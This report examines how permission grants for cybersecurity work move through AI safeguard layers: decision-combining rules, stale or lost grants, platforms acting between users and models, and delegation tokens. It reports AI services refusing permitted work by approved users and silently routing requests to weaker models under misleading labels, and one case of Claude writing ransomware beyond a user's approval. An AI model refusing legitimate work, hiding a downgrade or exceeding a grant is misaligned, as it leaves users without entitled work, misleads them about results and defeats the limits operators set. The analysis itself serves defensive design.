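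Tokens can also be stolen. A plain macaroon is a bearer credential, so it works for whoever has it. Someone who copied the agent's token from a log could use it until 15:00, but only for the login page, while a stolen API key allows everything the project may do. AgentCap makes a stolen token less useful because its gateway checks that the agent presenting the token is the one it was issued to. A company can go further by requiring whoever presents the token to prove they also hold a separate key. None of this helps if the thief has the engineer's login and can request new tokens as her. With OpenAI's current setting, a thief who has the project's API key can usually just fill in access_programs.cyber.

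## Whether safeguards should share one decision or each decide alone

An AI company can record the engineer's grant on her account, in the choice of model or in each request. In all three designs, something still has to decide whether the grant covers her current request. One component could decide for every safeguard layer, or each layer could decide for itself.

The usual vocabulary for this comes from XACML, the standards body OASIS's language for writing access rules. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) separates the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules, from the policy enforcement point, which requests a decision and carries it out. A classifier that labels a request as exploit development and then blocks it does both jobs. If it instead sent its label to a central service and waited for a decision, it would only be an enforcement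 point.

### The case for a single decision

OASIS had large companies in mind, where the legal, finance and personnel departments each manage part of the security policy, and mail servers, remote-access systems and other machines enforce it. If staff configure each machine separately, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and it is "virtually impossible to obtain a consolidated view of the safeguards" in effect.

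What a verified user is permitted to do with an AI model can also change. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models but not others, and OpenAI says it is working to extend the reduction to all Blue users of GPT-6 Astra. If each safeguard has its own copy of the rule, someone will have to update every copy on the same day, whereas a single decision point would need only one update.

Google has shown that a shared decision can be fast and reliable on a very large scale. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Calendar, Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. The system completed over 95% of permission checks within 10 milliseconds and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. It also gave users consistent results and let Google's engineers solve the difficult problems once instead of separately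 for each service.

Sharing one decision also leaves fewer chances for an error to block a permitted request. Suppose each of five layers looks up the grant separately, with a 2% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the engineer's permitted request gets through all five only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If all five layers use one decision with the same error rate, it gets through 98% of the time.

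### The case for separate decisions

By the same arithmetic, separate decisions are better when the sender is an attacker. If each of five layers independently misses one harmful request in five, only about one in 3,000 gets past all of them. A single decision with that error rate would let through one in five. Real classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so the benefit is smaller in practice, but it is a large part of the reason for having several layers.

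If safeguards share one decision, a single fault can affect them all. In June 2025, a policy change triggered a fault in Google's central policy-checking service and disrupted Google Cloud, according to an incident report quoted by Willison (2025). An administrative mistake can have a similar effect. Anthropic counts every administrator of a Claude Console organisation towards the 75-user limit on Red Team Access, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. Adding one administrator too many could therefore stop all of a company's penetration testers from working.

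A decision made when the request arrives also can't take account of an answer the model hasn't written yet. The engineer's request may produce a program that only shows that the password check fails, or one that also installs a back door, and the output classifier is the layer that can distinguish them. The classifier could solve this by requesting another decision after processing the program, but the central service would then depend on the classifier's judgement of the content, and a trained refusal can't request a decision at all.

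### How XACML combines decisions

XACML allows several rules to apply to one request. Each rule returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule doesn't concern this request) or Indeterminate (something prevented a decision). The author of a policy then chooses how to combine the results. The main options, which OASIS kept in its 2024 draft of version 4.0, are:

- Deny-overrides: one Deny makes the combined result Deny.
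- Permit-overrides: one Permit makes the combined result Permit.
- First-applicable: the result is that of the first rule in the list that applies.

Suppose the engineer's grant covers her request for a program to prove the login flaw is real. The account check, input classifier and router all receive the grant, and the company tells the model about it through a protected channel. But nobody has set up the output classifier to receive it. Later, a thief uses her login to ask for ransomware, which no tier permits.

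| Layer, in order | Receives the grant | Engineer's program | Thief's ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Yes | Permit | Permit |
| Input classifier | Yes | Permit | Deny |
| Router | Yes | Permit | Deny |
| Model | Yes | Permit | Deny |
| Output classifier | No | Deny | Deny |
| **Result under deny-overrides** | | Deny | Deny |
| **Result under permit-overrides** | | Permit | Permit |
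| **Result under first-applicable** | | Permit | Permit |

Under deny-overrides, the engineer gets her program only if all five layers return Permit. The output classifier returns Deny for every working exploit, whoever asked for it, so her program is always blocked. Improving the other four layers or adding a sixth that recognises the grant would not change this.

The other two rules give the engineer her program, but they also give the thief ransomware, because the account check returns Permit for any request from an account with a valid grant. Putting the input classifier first would make first-applicable give the right result for both requests, but the classifier would then decide both cases alone, and the layers after it would add no protection.

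AI services mostly behave as if they used deny-overrides, whether or not anyone chose it, because a layer that can block a request can do so whatever the others decide. This is a sensible default for a safety system, but the output classifier returns the same Deny for a dangerous answer as for a permitted one if it never received the user's grant.

XACML can distinguish these cases. Suppose the output classifier's rule denies exploits unless the request has a suitable grant. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty list, so a request that has lost its grant looks like one that never had any, and the rule returns Deny. If the rule's author marks the attribute as required, the rule instead returns Indeterminate with the status code `missing-attribute`, and the response can list what was missing.

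Deny-overrides makes the combined result Indeterminate too, despite the four Permits. But OASIS allows the enforcement point to add the missing attribute and resubmit the request. The output classifier's rule then has the grant and no longer denies the request. For this to work, requests from users without a grant must explicitly record that there is none, or every one of them will produce the same error.

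### Sharing the facts but not the judgement

A compromise is to have a gateway check the grant once and give every layer the same verified facts, while each layer still judges the content for itself. A layer that objects to something also reports whether its block is adjustable, meaning that a suitable tier can lift it, or absolute, meaning that it applies to everyone. The gateway then follows this rule:

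> Deliver the answer if no layer reports an absolute block and the grant covers every activity that a layer reports as adjustable.

Anthropic's published rules already separate adjustable restrictions from absolute ones. The restriction on exploit development is adjustable, because Red Team Access permits that work, whereas the ban on extortion is absolute. The report also has to include the field of work, because permission for cyber work doesn't apply in biology.

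For the engineer's request, the gateway would send each layer her tier (Daybreak Blue), the purpose (`payroll/login-page`) and the expiry time. The layers might then exchange the following information (the reason codes are invented).

| Layer | What else it receives | What it returns | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Account history and security settings | No block | `account_ok` |
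| Input classifier | The conversation | Adjustable block | `cyber.validate_flaw` |
| Router | The input classifier's report and a list of models the tier covers | No block; selects GPT-6 Sol | `tier_model_selected` |
| Model | The conversation | An answer | `answered` |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it | Adjustable block | `cyber.exploit_code` |

The gateway finds that Daybreak Blue covers both reported activities, so it lifts the blocks. This works even if the output classifier never receives the grant, because it would still report `cyber.exploit_code` as adjustable and the gateway would still deliver the program. For the thief's ransomware, a single absolute block from any layer would stop the answer.

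The gateway is still a shared point of failure, but a fault in its record of grants could release only work that some tier permits. The design depends more on the classifiers, which must now label a request correctly as well as detect it. If all of them mistook ransomware for an ordinary exploit, they would report it as adjustable and the thief would get it.

The gateway can lift a classifier's block and deliver the answer behind it, but it can't do the same for a trained refusal, because the model hasn't produced an answer. The gateway can only detect the refusal and attach a code such as `model_refusal`, so the engineer knows to try a model that refuses less.

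### What a reason code should tell the user

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) already defines standard messages between enforcement and decision points. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, if useful, the circumstances. The decision point returns true or false and can include reasons.

In one of their examples, the administrator gets the number of the policy that a request failed, while the user learns only that they lack the necessary privileges and should contact the administrator. An AI company could do the same to avoid helping attackers. The engineer's administrator needs to know which layer blocked her and why, but a stranger who got the same details could use them to reword a request until it passed.

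*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to that standard, draws a distinction close to the one between adjustable and absolute blocks. If someone could approve the denied action, the response includes an `access_request` object with an expiry time. Otherwise, the enforcement point must treat the denial as one that an access request can't change. The denial stays in force while a request is pending, and after approval the enforcement point must get a new decision.

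McGuinness also distinguishes missing authority from missing information. An engineer with Defense Access who wants to develop offensive tools lacks authority and needs a higher tier. An engineer whose valid tier never reached the output classifier already has the authority she needs, so sending her an application form would waste her time. The two cases should therefore have different codes.

OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error does part of this by distinguishing a safeguard's block from a trained refusal. But OpenAI lists several reasons why an approved user may get a cyber safety message, including that the request looks high risk, that it is too ambiguous, or that the user is on a standard model instead of a specialised one. Each reason calls for a different response from the engineer, and she can't tell from `cyber_policy` which one applies.

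### Decisions based on old information

A decision can follow the right rule and still be wrong because the facts have changed. OpenAI allows about 15 minutes for a change in a grant to take effect in API projects, and about 10 in ChatGPT workspaces. During that delay, an engineer with a new grant may still get refusals, and one who has lost her grant may still be able to use it.

Under deny-overrides, keeping a separate copy of the grant in each layer makes new grants take effect later, and cancelled grants end sooner, on average than a single shared copy would. Suppose five layers each update their copy at a random moment within 15 minutes of a change, and each would block the request without a grant. A new grant starts working only when the last layer has updated, which takes 12.5 minutes on average. A cancelled grant stops working as soon as the first layer updates, which takes 2.5 minutes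 on average. With a single shared copy, both changes would take 7.5 minutes on average.

Separate copies of a user's permission take longer to restore permitted work, but they stop a user sooner after the permission is cancelled. They also make faults harder to diagnose, because the engineer's request may fail at the input classifier on one attempt and at the output classifier on the next. A shared copy would need to update about three times as fast to block cancelled permissions as quickly.

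Pang and colleagues describe a more specific danger that they call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's list of permitted readers, then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, he can read the new material.

Something similar could happen at the payroll company. An administrator removes a contractor from the security role, then tells the engineer it's safe to put the code for a new payment system in the shared workspace. If the safeguards still use the old role list, the contractor can get an exploit for code that the engineer shared only because the contractor was supposed to have lost access.

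Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. When someone changes a document, the service using Zanzibar requests a check against the latest permissions and stores the resulting zookie with the new version. When someone later tries to read that version, Zanzibar checks permission data at least as recent as the zookie. Bob's removal came before Charlie's addition, so the check has to include it.

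Zanzibar doesn't need the very latest data for every check. Fetching it each time would require slow communication between distant data centres. Checks that could use data more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as those that needed newer data, and Zanzibar could usually answer them from a nearby copy.

An AI company could borrow the idea by attaching a version number to the grant at the gateway and requiring every layer to use that version or a later one. Zanzibar is stricter with its own configuration, choosing one point in time for each request so that all the servers in a cluster that work on the request use the configuration from that moment.

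However, the zookie protects only new material. Bob may briefly keep access to the old version of the document, which is often tolerable because he could have read it before. An AI service has less reason to accept this delay, because every answer is new. A contractor who asks for an exploit ten minutes after losing his role gets something he never had. For high-risk work, then, the better model is Zanzibar's check on changes to a document, which always uses the latest permissions. (An agent that is already running when its user loses the grant raises further problems.)

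### When the grant service is unavailable

Sometimes a layer can't check the grant. Gazitt and colleagues make a decision default to false when there is an error, and Pang and colleagues say Google's services would have to deny access if they couldn't get explicit authorization. OASIS calls an enforcement point "deny-biased" if it treats everything except Permit as a denial. It also defines a permit-biased version, which lets a request through unless it receives a Deny.

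With AI grants, failing closed removes only the engineer's raised permission. The ordinary safeguards still let her write and review code. Failing open would treat everyone as if they had a grant, including people who never applied for one.

After its 2025 outage, Google promised to make its policy-checking service fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed, according to the incident report Ventrata reproduced on its status page. That is reasonable for usage quotas, one of the things the service checks, because a missed check lets a customer use somewhat more than their share. Failing open is riskier for cyber safeguards, because a missed check could give a stranger a working exploit.

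Between these extremes, a company can rely for a while on the last successful check. Microsoft's *Conditional Access* explains how Entra, its sign-in service for organisations, does this during an outage. A backup system refuses new sessions but continues existing ones if the user had already met requirements such as multi-factor authentication. The user must have signed in with the same app and device within the past three days, and their access must not have been revoked since. The backup system treats facts such as group membership as unchanged. Administrators can turn this off for individual policies if they would rather block people than rely on old information.

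The same approach could work for a low-risk task, such as analysing a suspicious file that arrived in the payroll company's email. If the gateway confirmed the engineer's Daybreak Blue grant 20 minutes ago and has received no cancellation, it could accept the grant for up to an hour, for the same workspace and model. Incident response is often urgent, and an explanation of one malicious file would be of relatively little use to a thief.

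An hour is much shorter than Microsoft's three days, which limits how long an attacker could misuse a remembered grant. OASIS warns that an attacker may delete messages between components, and that a well-designed system shouldn't make a wrong decision as a result. A remembered grant doesn't fully meet this standard, because someone with a stolen login who could also block the cancellation message would keep the grant until the time limit ran out.

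For a high-risk task, such as chaining several flaws into a complete attack under Daybreak Red, the gateway should require a current check. If it can't get one, it should stop the request and return a code such as `grant_check_unavailable`, with a time to try again. Silently applying the ordinary safeguards would be worse, because the engineer might not notice that she had lost the grant. Her nightly script could read the code, requeue the job and run it once the service recovered.

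## What happens when a safeguard does not see the permission

A grant can fail even when the service that stores it is working normally. One layer may apply the wrong setting, or the record may no longer contain the engineer's tier. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that approved users sometimes get blocked, but they give almost no numbers. Users describe particular failures in detail on forums. Nobody can check most of these accounts, and people whose access works have little reason to post, so the reports are better evidence of how grants fail than of how often they fail.

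### February 2026: an older model answers

On February 12, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying customer noticed that the model had become much slower since the morning and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, the customer asked whether anyone else was being "silently" moved to the older model.

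The likely cause was a new safeguard. OpenAI said its classifiers sent traffic with signs of suspicious cyber activity to GPT-5.2. It expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no percentage. At the time, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a message when this happened, and OpenAI promised the same for its other products within days. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a notice that listed the notifications as still only planned. Some people therefore got a weaker model with no message, though they could find its name in the logs.

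Even if "very small portion" was accurate, the effect on security teams could have been large. Suppose 1% of Codex traffic was security work and OpenAI rerouted 0.2% of all traffic, all of it security work. One in five security requests would then have gone to the weaker model.

Most of the people affected probably had no grant for a safeguard to miss, and were affected by a classifier's mistake or a deliberate precaution. The Hacker News customer may be an exception. In a later comment, the customer wrote that "it's back today", even after verifying at the page OpenAI had set up for this purpose. The comment seems to mean that the rerouting had returned. If so, some layer was ignoring a valid verification. This is one person's remark, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

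The classifier kept making mistakes after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, collects complaints from OpenAI's public bug tracker. By April, these included complaints from a programmer tidying up a user interface and a contestant in a machine-learning competition. Vaughan adds that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests, including those unrelated to security.

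### August 2026: approvals disappear

The August failure affected people who definitely had a grant. On August 19, several people wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had lost Daybreak Blue. One had passed verification on August 11 and used the tier for eight days, and another had used it for one day. They had received no warning, and the verification page prompted them to start again as if they had never applied.

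OpenAI replied there that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. It said it had emailed them instructions, but it did not say how many users were affected.

The instructions made things worse for some users. They reported that the identity check seemed to succeed but ended in a rejection, and that the page blocked further attempts after three. One user found that OpenAI's system still listed the account as eligible but recorded the new verification as failed. Another wrote that support staff had confirmed that the technical fault caused the loss, then said they could not restore the old approval or change the new result.

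OpenAI later described the incident a little differently. On its help page, it says that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and that it reviews new applications under its current requirements. This leaves two possibilities:

- The fault damaged valid approvals. In that case OpenAI took permission from people who should have kept it, and the later rejections made the error worse.
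- The fault approved people without a proper check. In that case removing their access was a correction, and some of the rejections may have been right.

OpenAI calls the incident "our error" and apologises, which fits both explanations. The help page slightly favours the second, because OpenAI says there that it removed the access itself after correcting the fault.

The August fault doesn't explain every complaint. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, one user described several months of failed attempts, and another had cancelled a Codex subscription over the problem. OpenAI replied that similar symptoms could have different causes, and that passing the identity check did not by itself mean access had been approved and set up. It also said that users who were denied verification could not retry or appeal at the time.

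Individuals can now lose Daybreak Blue for a legitimate reason that looks much the same. Since October 1, they have needed OpenAI's stricter account security and a physical security key. Someone who removes their only qualifying key can lose the approval, and adding a new key does not restore it, so they have to verify their identity again.

### Approved by Anthropic and still blocked

There is less public evidence about Anthropic. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users "may still experience blocks on legitimate work".

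Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filed more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about usage-policy blocks on apparently harmless work, according to SC Media's summary of a report by The Register. Some said Claude didn't recognise their approved cyber exemptions when they used the API. This is the closest public example of a safeguard that never received the grant, but there is a simpler explanation. Anthropic's approval covered one organisation ID, so a customer approved on a Claude account would not have had the exemption when working through a separate API account.

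People who use Claude through another company's product may have no way to apply, as a customer of the code editor Cursor complained in *Cyber blocks*.

Anthropic now tells approved users who are still blocked to ask whether their administrator has assigned them access, check their workspace, and make sure the work falls within their tier. These checks find customer mistakes, but they would not reveal that a classifier had failed to receive the setting.

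Some of Anthropic's rules can also suspend a grant that everyone is using properly. For example, exceeding the seat limit on Red Team Access by even one administrator cuts off every workspace. Claude Console displays the seat count, so an administrator can find the cause quickly, but a tester whose requests suddenly start to fail has much less information about why.

Another such rule takes effect on December 15, 2026, when Defense Access stops allowing API keys. Anthropic keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the tier's requirements. If the engineer's nightly scanning script still signs in with a key on that date, it will probably lose the grant or stop working, even though her approval hasn't changed.

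### What can cause it

These cases and the companies' troubleshooting advice suggest six explanations for a refusal that an approved user did not expect.

| Cause | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong account or project | The engineer uses a key from her company's default project | The customer |
| Unsupported endpoint | Her script calls GPT-6.1 Terra through the older Chat Completions interface | The customer |
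| Missing setting | Her request to Terra leaves out the Daybreak field | The customer |
| Unaware layer | An output classifier never receives her tier | The AI company |
| Lost record | A fault deletes her approval | The AI company |
| Correct refusal | She asks for work that her tier doesn't cover | Nobody, unless she qualifies for a higher tier |

Most of the published advice concerns the customer's own setup. OpenAI lists four common reasons why access may not appear: the wrong organisation or workspace, reliance on the list of available models, a mismatch in the list of approved users, and unfinished setup. These may be the problems its support staff usually find. OpenAI may also list them because customers can fix them, whereas customers cannot repair a classifier.

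Public evidence is weakest for cases where a safeguard does not see the permission. OpenAI says an approved user may get a cyber safety message because "a product or API safety control is still applied to the request", but this could describe either a deliberate restriction or a fault. Only someone with the company's internal logs could tell which it was.

### Why the causes look alike

When the engineer asks Terra to prove that the login page has a flaw and gets a polite refusal, almost any row of the table could explain the refusal. She may have forgotten the field or used the wrong endpoint. Her company may have only Daybreak Blue, which does not reduce refusals on Terra unless the organisation also has Red. Or the setup may be right, and the model may have declined because of its training.

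Error codes could do more to identify why a request failed. OpenAI returns `cyber_policy` when it has temporarily revoked a customer's access to a model because of suspicious traffic. For organisations with zero data retention, it also returns this code when it blocks a single request. The customer can respond to a single block by rewording the request, but a loss of access may last seven days unless support staff restore it sooner.

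The engineer can lose access because of a colleague's requests. Customers can attach an identifier to each request to show which of their users it came from. If a company hasn't done this, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

Error messages can also mislead. One person who lost Daybreak Blue in August was told that the model "is not supported when using Codex with a ChatGPT account." Five months earlier, customers on free and paid plans had received the same message about GPT-5.4, according to the forum thread *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026). Those customers were trying to use an ordinary model that required no grant. Someone who searched for the message in August could easily have concluded that their subscription was the problem.

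Support staff may not be able to resolve the problem either. OpenAI says they cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also means an honest applicant cannot tell whether a rejection was correct or an error.

### An error, a notice or a hidden fallback

An error at least makes the failure obvious. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes one that Claude Code returned in April. He is a security researcher who had asked about new settings in Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code. The message told him that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. It also linked to the application form for verified access and suggested an older model. He applied, and Anthropic approved him within days. (Claude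 then wrote ransomware for him, which his approval excluded, so the safeguards went from blocking too much to blocking too little.)

Work can continue on a fallback model with a visible notice, but the notice's usefulness depends on its wording. Vaughan quotes a Codex banner that warned users of flags for possible cybersecurity risk and added, "Responses may take longer." A user could reasonably expect the same answer after a delay, even though a less capable model might be writing it. OpenAI's current messages can state that the request went to a fallback model. But nobody is watching for a banner when the engineer's nightly script runs, so the script would have to check the model named in each response.

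A hidden fallback is the most harmful of the three because it can turn a missing permission into a false conclusion about the code. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the login page has a serious flaw. The model the engineer chose would find such a flaw 80% of the time and the fallback 40% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. These figures are invented, but the calculation is general:

> chance of a flaw after a clean report = missed flaws ÷ (missed flaws + pages with no flaw)
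>
> chosen model: 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.80) ≈ 5%
>
> fallback model: 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.80) ≈ 13%

The engineer reads the clean report and thinks the remaining risk is about 5%. If the fallback wrote the report, the risk is more than twice that, and she may release the page without the second review she would have asked for had she known.

Checking the model's name helps only if the name is right. In August 2026, users reported in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) that ChatGPT displayed "5.6 Sol used" on answers that a smaller model had written. One user found the smaller model's name in a separate technical field. OpenAI said it was investigating. The reports did not involve grants, but a user whose authorization was dropped would rely on the same label.

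### How small error rates add up

Dropped authorizations could be common even if each layer worked well on its own. If five layers each honour a valid grant 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five honour it only 90.4% of the time. Each team at the AI company could measure its own layer, find a 2% error rate and might not see a problem.

Whether the layers fail independently matters little unless their errors tend to overlap. If no two layers ever failed on the same request, 90% of requests would get through, almost the same as before. If all five always failed together, 98% would. The real figure is probably somewhere between, since some faults, such as a lost record, affect every layer at once.

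Agents make the problem worse because one task can take many requests. If the engineer's agent needs 20 permitted requests and each has a 90.4% chance of getting through, all 20 will get through only about 13% of the time. An agent can often retry or work around a refusal, so it should finish the task more often than that. For a 90% chance of finishing without any refusals, each layer would have to apply the permission correctly on about 99.9% of requests.

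That calculation assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently, but many of the reported failures were not independent. When OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from an account, every later request that needed it failed, while other customers noticed nothing. An average success rate of 90% could mean that every customer with a grant loses one request in ten, or that one in ten of those customers loses every request. A company that tracked only the average could not tell which was happening.

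### Testing the grant with a direct request

OpenAI recommends that customers who aren't sure whether their access works send a direct request through its Responses API. The customer uses a key from the enabled project, names the approved model and sets the matching Daybreak level. OpenAI warns against relying on its list of available models, because some approved models work before they appear there.

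Only approved customers can call the restricted model GPT-5.6-Cyber, so an answer from it means that the project has permission to use it. An answer from GPT-6 Sol is weaker evidence, because anyone can call Sol and the grant only changes how often it refuses. An answer to an everyday programming question therefore doesn't show whether the project has the grant.

The engineer would learn more by choosing a request that her tier permits and the ordinary safeguards usually block. She could send it to Sol twice, once with the field set to `standard` and once with `daybreak_blue`:

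- If only the Blue request gets an answer, the grant is probably working.
- If both get answers, the request was too mild to test anything.
- If neither does, some layer may have dropped the grant, but the work may also lie outside her tier, or the model may have been trained to decline it.

She shouldn't do this too often, because a series of requests meant to trigger the safeguards could itself look suspicious to the systems that review her account.

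A successful test also covers only one route. Codex with a ChatGPT login takes its permissions from workspace roles, so it can be set up wrongly even when the API works. The output classifier may accept a short demonstration and later stop a full exploit. A single test can also easily miss occasional failures. If five layers together dropped the grant on one request in ten, as in the calculation above, the test would still succeed about 90% of the time. The engineer would have to send about 30 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

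The AI companies could answer the question much more easily, because they know which accounts have grants and which requests their safeguards stopped. No company publishes how often it blocks approved users, what share of those blocks were mistakes, or how long it takes to restore a lost grant. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people lost Daybreak Blue in August or how many got it back. Its published completion rates come from its own tests, so they don't show how often a paying customer's grant reaches every layer in daily use.

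## Platforms and agents that stand between the user and the model

Many users reach the model through another platform, such as a code editor, a cloud provider or a security firm's product. When the payroll engineer does this, her request arrives from the platform's account. If the AI company can identify only the platform, it can't find her grant, and its safeguards block work she has permission to do. The platform may also have its own grant. If the AI company applies that grant to everything the platform sends, it gives the platform's customers access without anyone having checked them.

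### Users with no organisation to approve

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers Claude among its models. In the GitHub community thread *github copilot organization id for Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, a Copilot user asked how to apply for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The application required an Anthropic organisation ID, which Copilot users don't have. Another community member replied, "The customer Anthropic sees is GitHub, not you", and suggested opening an account with Anthropic directly. To approve users through Copilot instead, the two companies would have to build a system that sent a user's approval with each call. Neither company confirmed this explanation, but it fits Anthropic's rule at the time that approval belonged to one organisation ID.

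The Cursor customer in the forum thread *Cyber blocks* applied to Anthropic because Opus 4.8 was refusing most of their prompts. Anthropic told them to ask their platform for the form, but Cursor didn't have one. Cursor's staff said they were working on verification and would offer it to Enterprise teams first. Those teams had access by late June 2026, according to a dated copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes. In another thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, Cursor told a customer that users on individual plans still couldn't apply.

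Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* explains the Enterprise route. An administrator creates a group for the security team and applies on its behalf. If Anthropic approves, the administrator turns on a "Cyber" option for particular Claude models, and only members of that group get it. Cursor isn't a party to the agreement between the customer and Anthropic. Anthropic's terms require data retention, so Cursor can't honour its usual promise of zero data retention for these requests. The engineer's employer may therefore have to give up a privacy protection it negotiated with Cursor.

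Customers who put their own Anthropic API key into another company's tool avoid most of this. Their requests reach Anthropic under their own organisation, so Anthropic had them apply as direct customers.

### Linking an account to a verified organisation

Cloud customers had a similar problem before October 2026, because Anthropic's programme wasn't available on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two services that rent out AI models. Anthropic now lets an applicant link cloud accounts to an Anthropic account. The applicant enters the cloud account's ID, then proves administrative control by running a command or creating a role inside that account. After approval, the administrator turns on the tier for each linked account.

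A customer of a coding tool or other platform asks the platform for an enrolment link, signs in to Anthropic through it and confirms the connection. The platform must support the programme, and Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized Access by this route. Linking gives Anthropic a record that the customer is an organisation it has verified. The platform still has to label each request with the right customer, and Anthropic has to rely on that label.

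A platform can limit a grant even when everyone knows who the customer is, as happens on Amazon Bedrock. By default, Anthropic requires that people can review automated safety flags, and Bedrock doesn't yet support this. For now, only organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic plans to open it to others through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which an organisation will keep the data in cloud storage that it controls. Until then, an engineer with a valid approval could find work blocked on Amazon's cloud that she can do on Microsoft's.

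Google's Agent Platform supports the programme, but the customer must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for every model and location. A company that turns on sharing for Europe and later sends traffic through the United States would probably lose the grant on that traffic.

### When a platform uses its own grant for customers

A security firm may want to use its own permission to serve clients who have none. Anthropic requires separate approval for each such service or product and sorts them by how much control the client has over the model.

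| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the client receives | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's own staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The firm's software | Results, but never the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the client | Possibly the model's raw output | Not yet open |

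When Anthropic launched the new tiers in October, it was not accepting applications for constrained products either. Serving clients without approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic can remove a firm that does so.

These categories limit what a client can ask for, but they do less to establish whose system the work concerns. Suppose a firm sells a scanner as a constrained product, and a thief uploads stolen code from the payroll company's login page. The thief can't write a prompt, but the scanner may still report the flaw, because the thief directs its work by choosing the code. The firm has to check ownership itself. This is easier in a managed service, where staff can ask for a contract before they start. Anthropic limits managed services to systems that the client owns or operates.

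### The overlap rule

When a request passes through several parties, the permission that counts should be the part they all share:

> effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the platform may do ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means overlap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why both the user and the platform are included: a user may ask for something the platform's operator forbids, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the same principle when one agent hands part of its task to another.

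Account linking fits this rule because the engineer's grant counts and the platform can only narrow it. A managed service also fits, since the firm's staff are the users and they work under the firm's approval. In an unconstrained product, the client is the user. An unverified client has no grant, so the rule permits no restricted work, which may be why Anthropic hasn't opened this category.

A constrained product is an exception to the overlap rule. The client contributes no permission, and Anthropic relies on the product's design to prevent the client from gaining the firm's permission. This exception works like the override in stack inspection. The platform also needs its own authority for jobs such as billing, so the overlap rule should apply only to what the platform does on a user's behalf.

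### One request through four parties

Suppose the payroll company has Red Team Access and has assigned it to the engineer. She asks an agent on a coding platform to examine the login page. The agent finds a possible flaw and tells a sub-agent to confirm it.

| Party | Work it allows | Systems it allows | Permission left at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find flaws, confirm flaws, build attack tools | The payroll company's systems | All of these |
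| Platform | Find flaws, confirm flaws | Any code its customers have connected | Find and confirm flaws in the payroll company's connected code |
| Agent's task | Find flaws, confirm flaws | The login page and its test copy | Find and confirm flaws in those two |
| Sub-agent's task | Confirm flaws | The test copy | Confirm flaws in the test copy |

If the system added the permissions together, the sub-agent would have both the engineer's right to build attack tools and the platform's access to every customer's code. It could then build an attack on another customer, which neither the engineer nor the platform had permission to do.

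The overlap can also be too small for the sub-agent to finish, for example if the flaw turns out to depend on a database outside the test copy. The sub-agent then has to ask the agent, and if the agent's task doesn't cover the database either, the engineer has to widen the task. This delays the work, but it leaves the decision to someone who knows whether the company has authorised a test of the database.

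### A token that names both parties

The AI company can apply the rule only if it knows who is involved. OAuth, the standard family of protocols for letting one service act for a person at another, can provide this information through token exchange. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program trades one token for another. The program sends an authorization server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for. It can also include an actor token, which identifies the party doing the work.

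The new token can express either of two relationships. With impersonation, it identifies only the engineer, and a service that receives it can't tell her from the platform. With delegation, it names the engineer and the party acting for her. After three exchanges, the sub-agent's token might contain this:

> - Subject: the engineer
> - Permission: confirm flaws
> - Expires: 15:00
> - Current actor: the sub-agent
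> - Earlier actors: the agent, and before it the platform

Such a token addresses both failures described at the start of this section, because the AI company can find the engineer's grant and tell her apart from the platform's other customers. Few organisations can trace an agent's work this well today. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Strata in which only 28% could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

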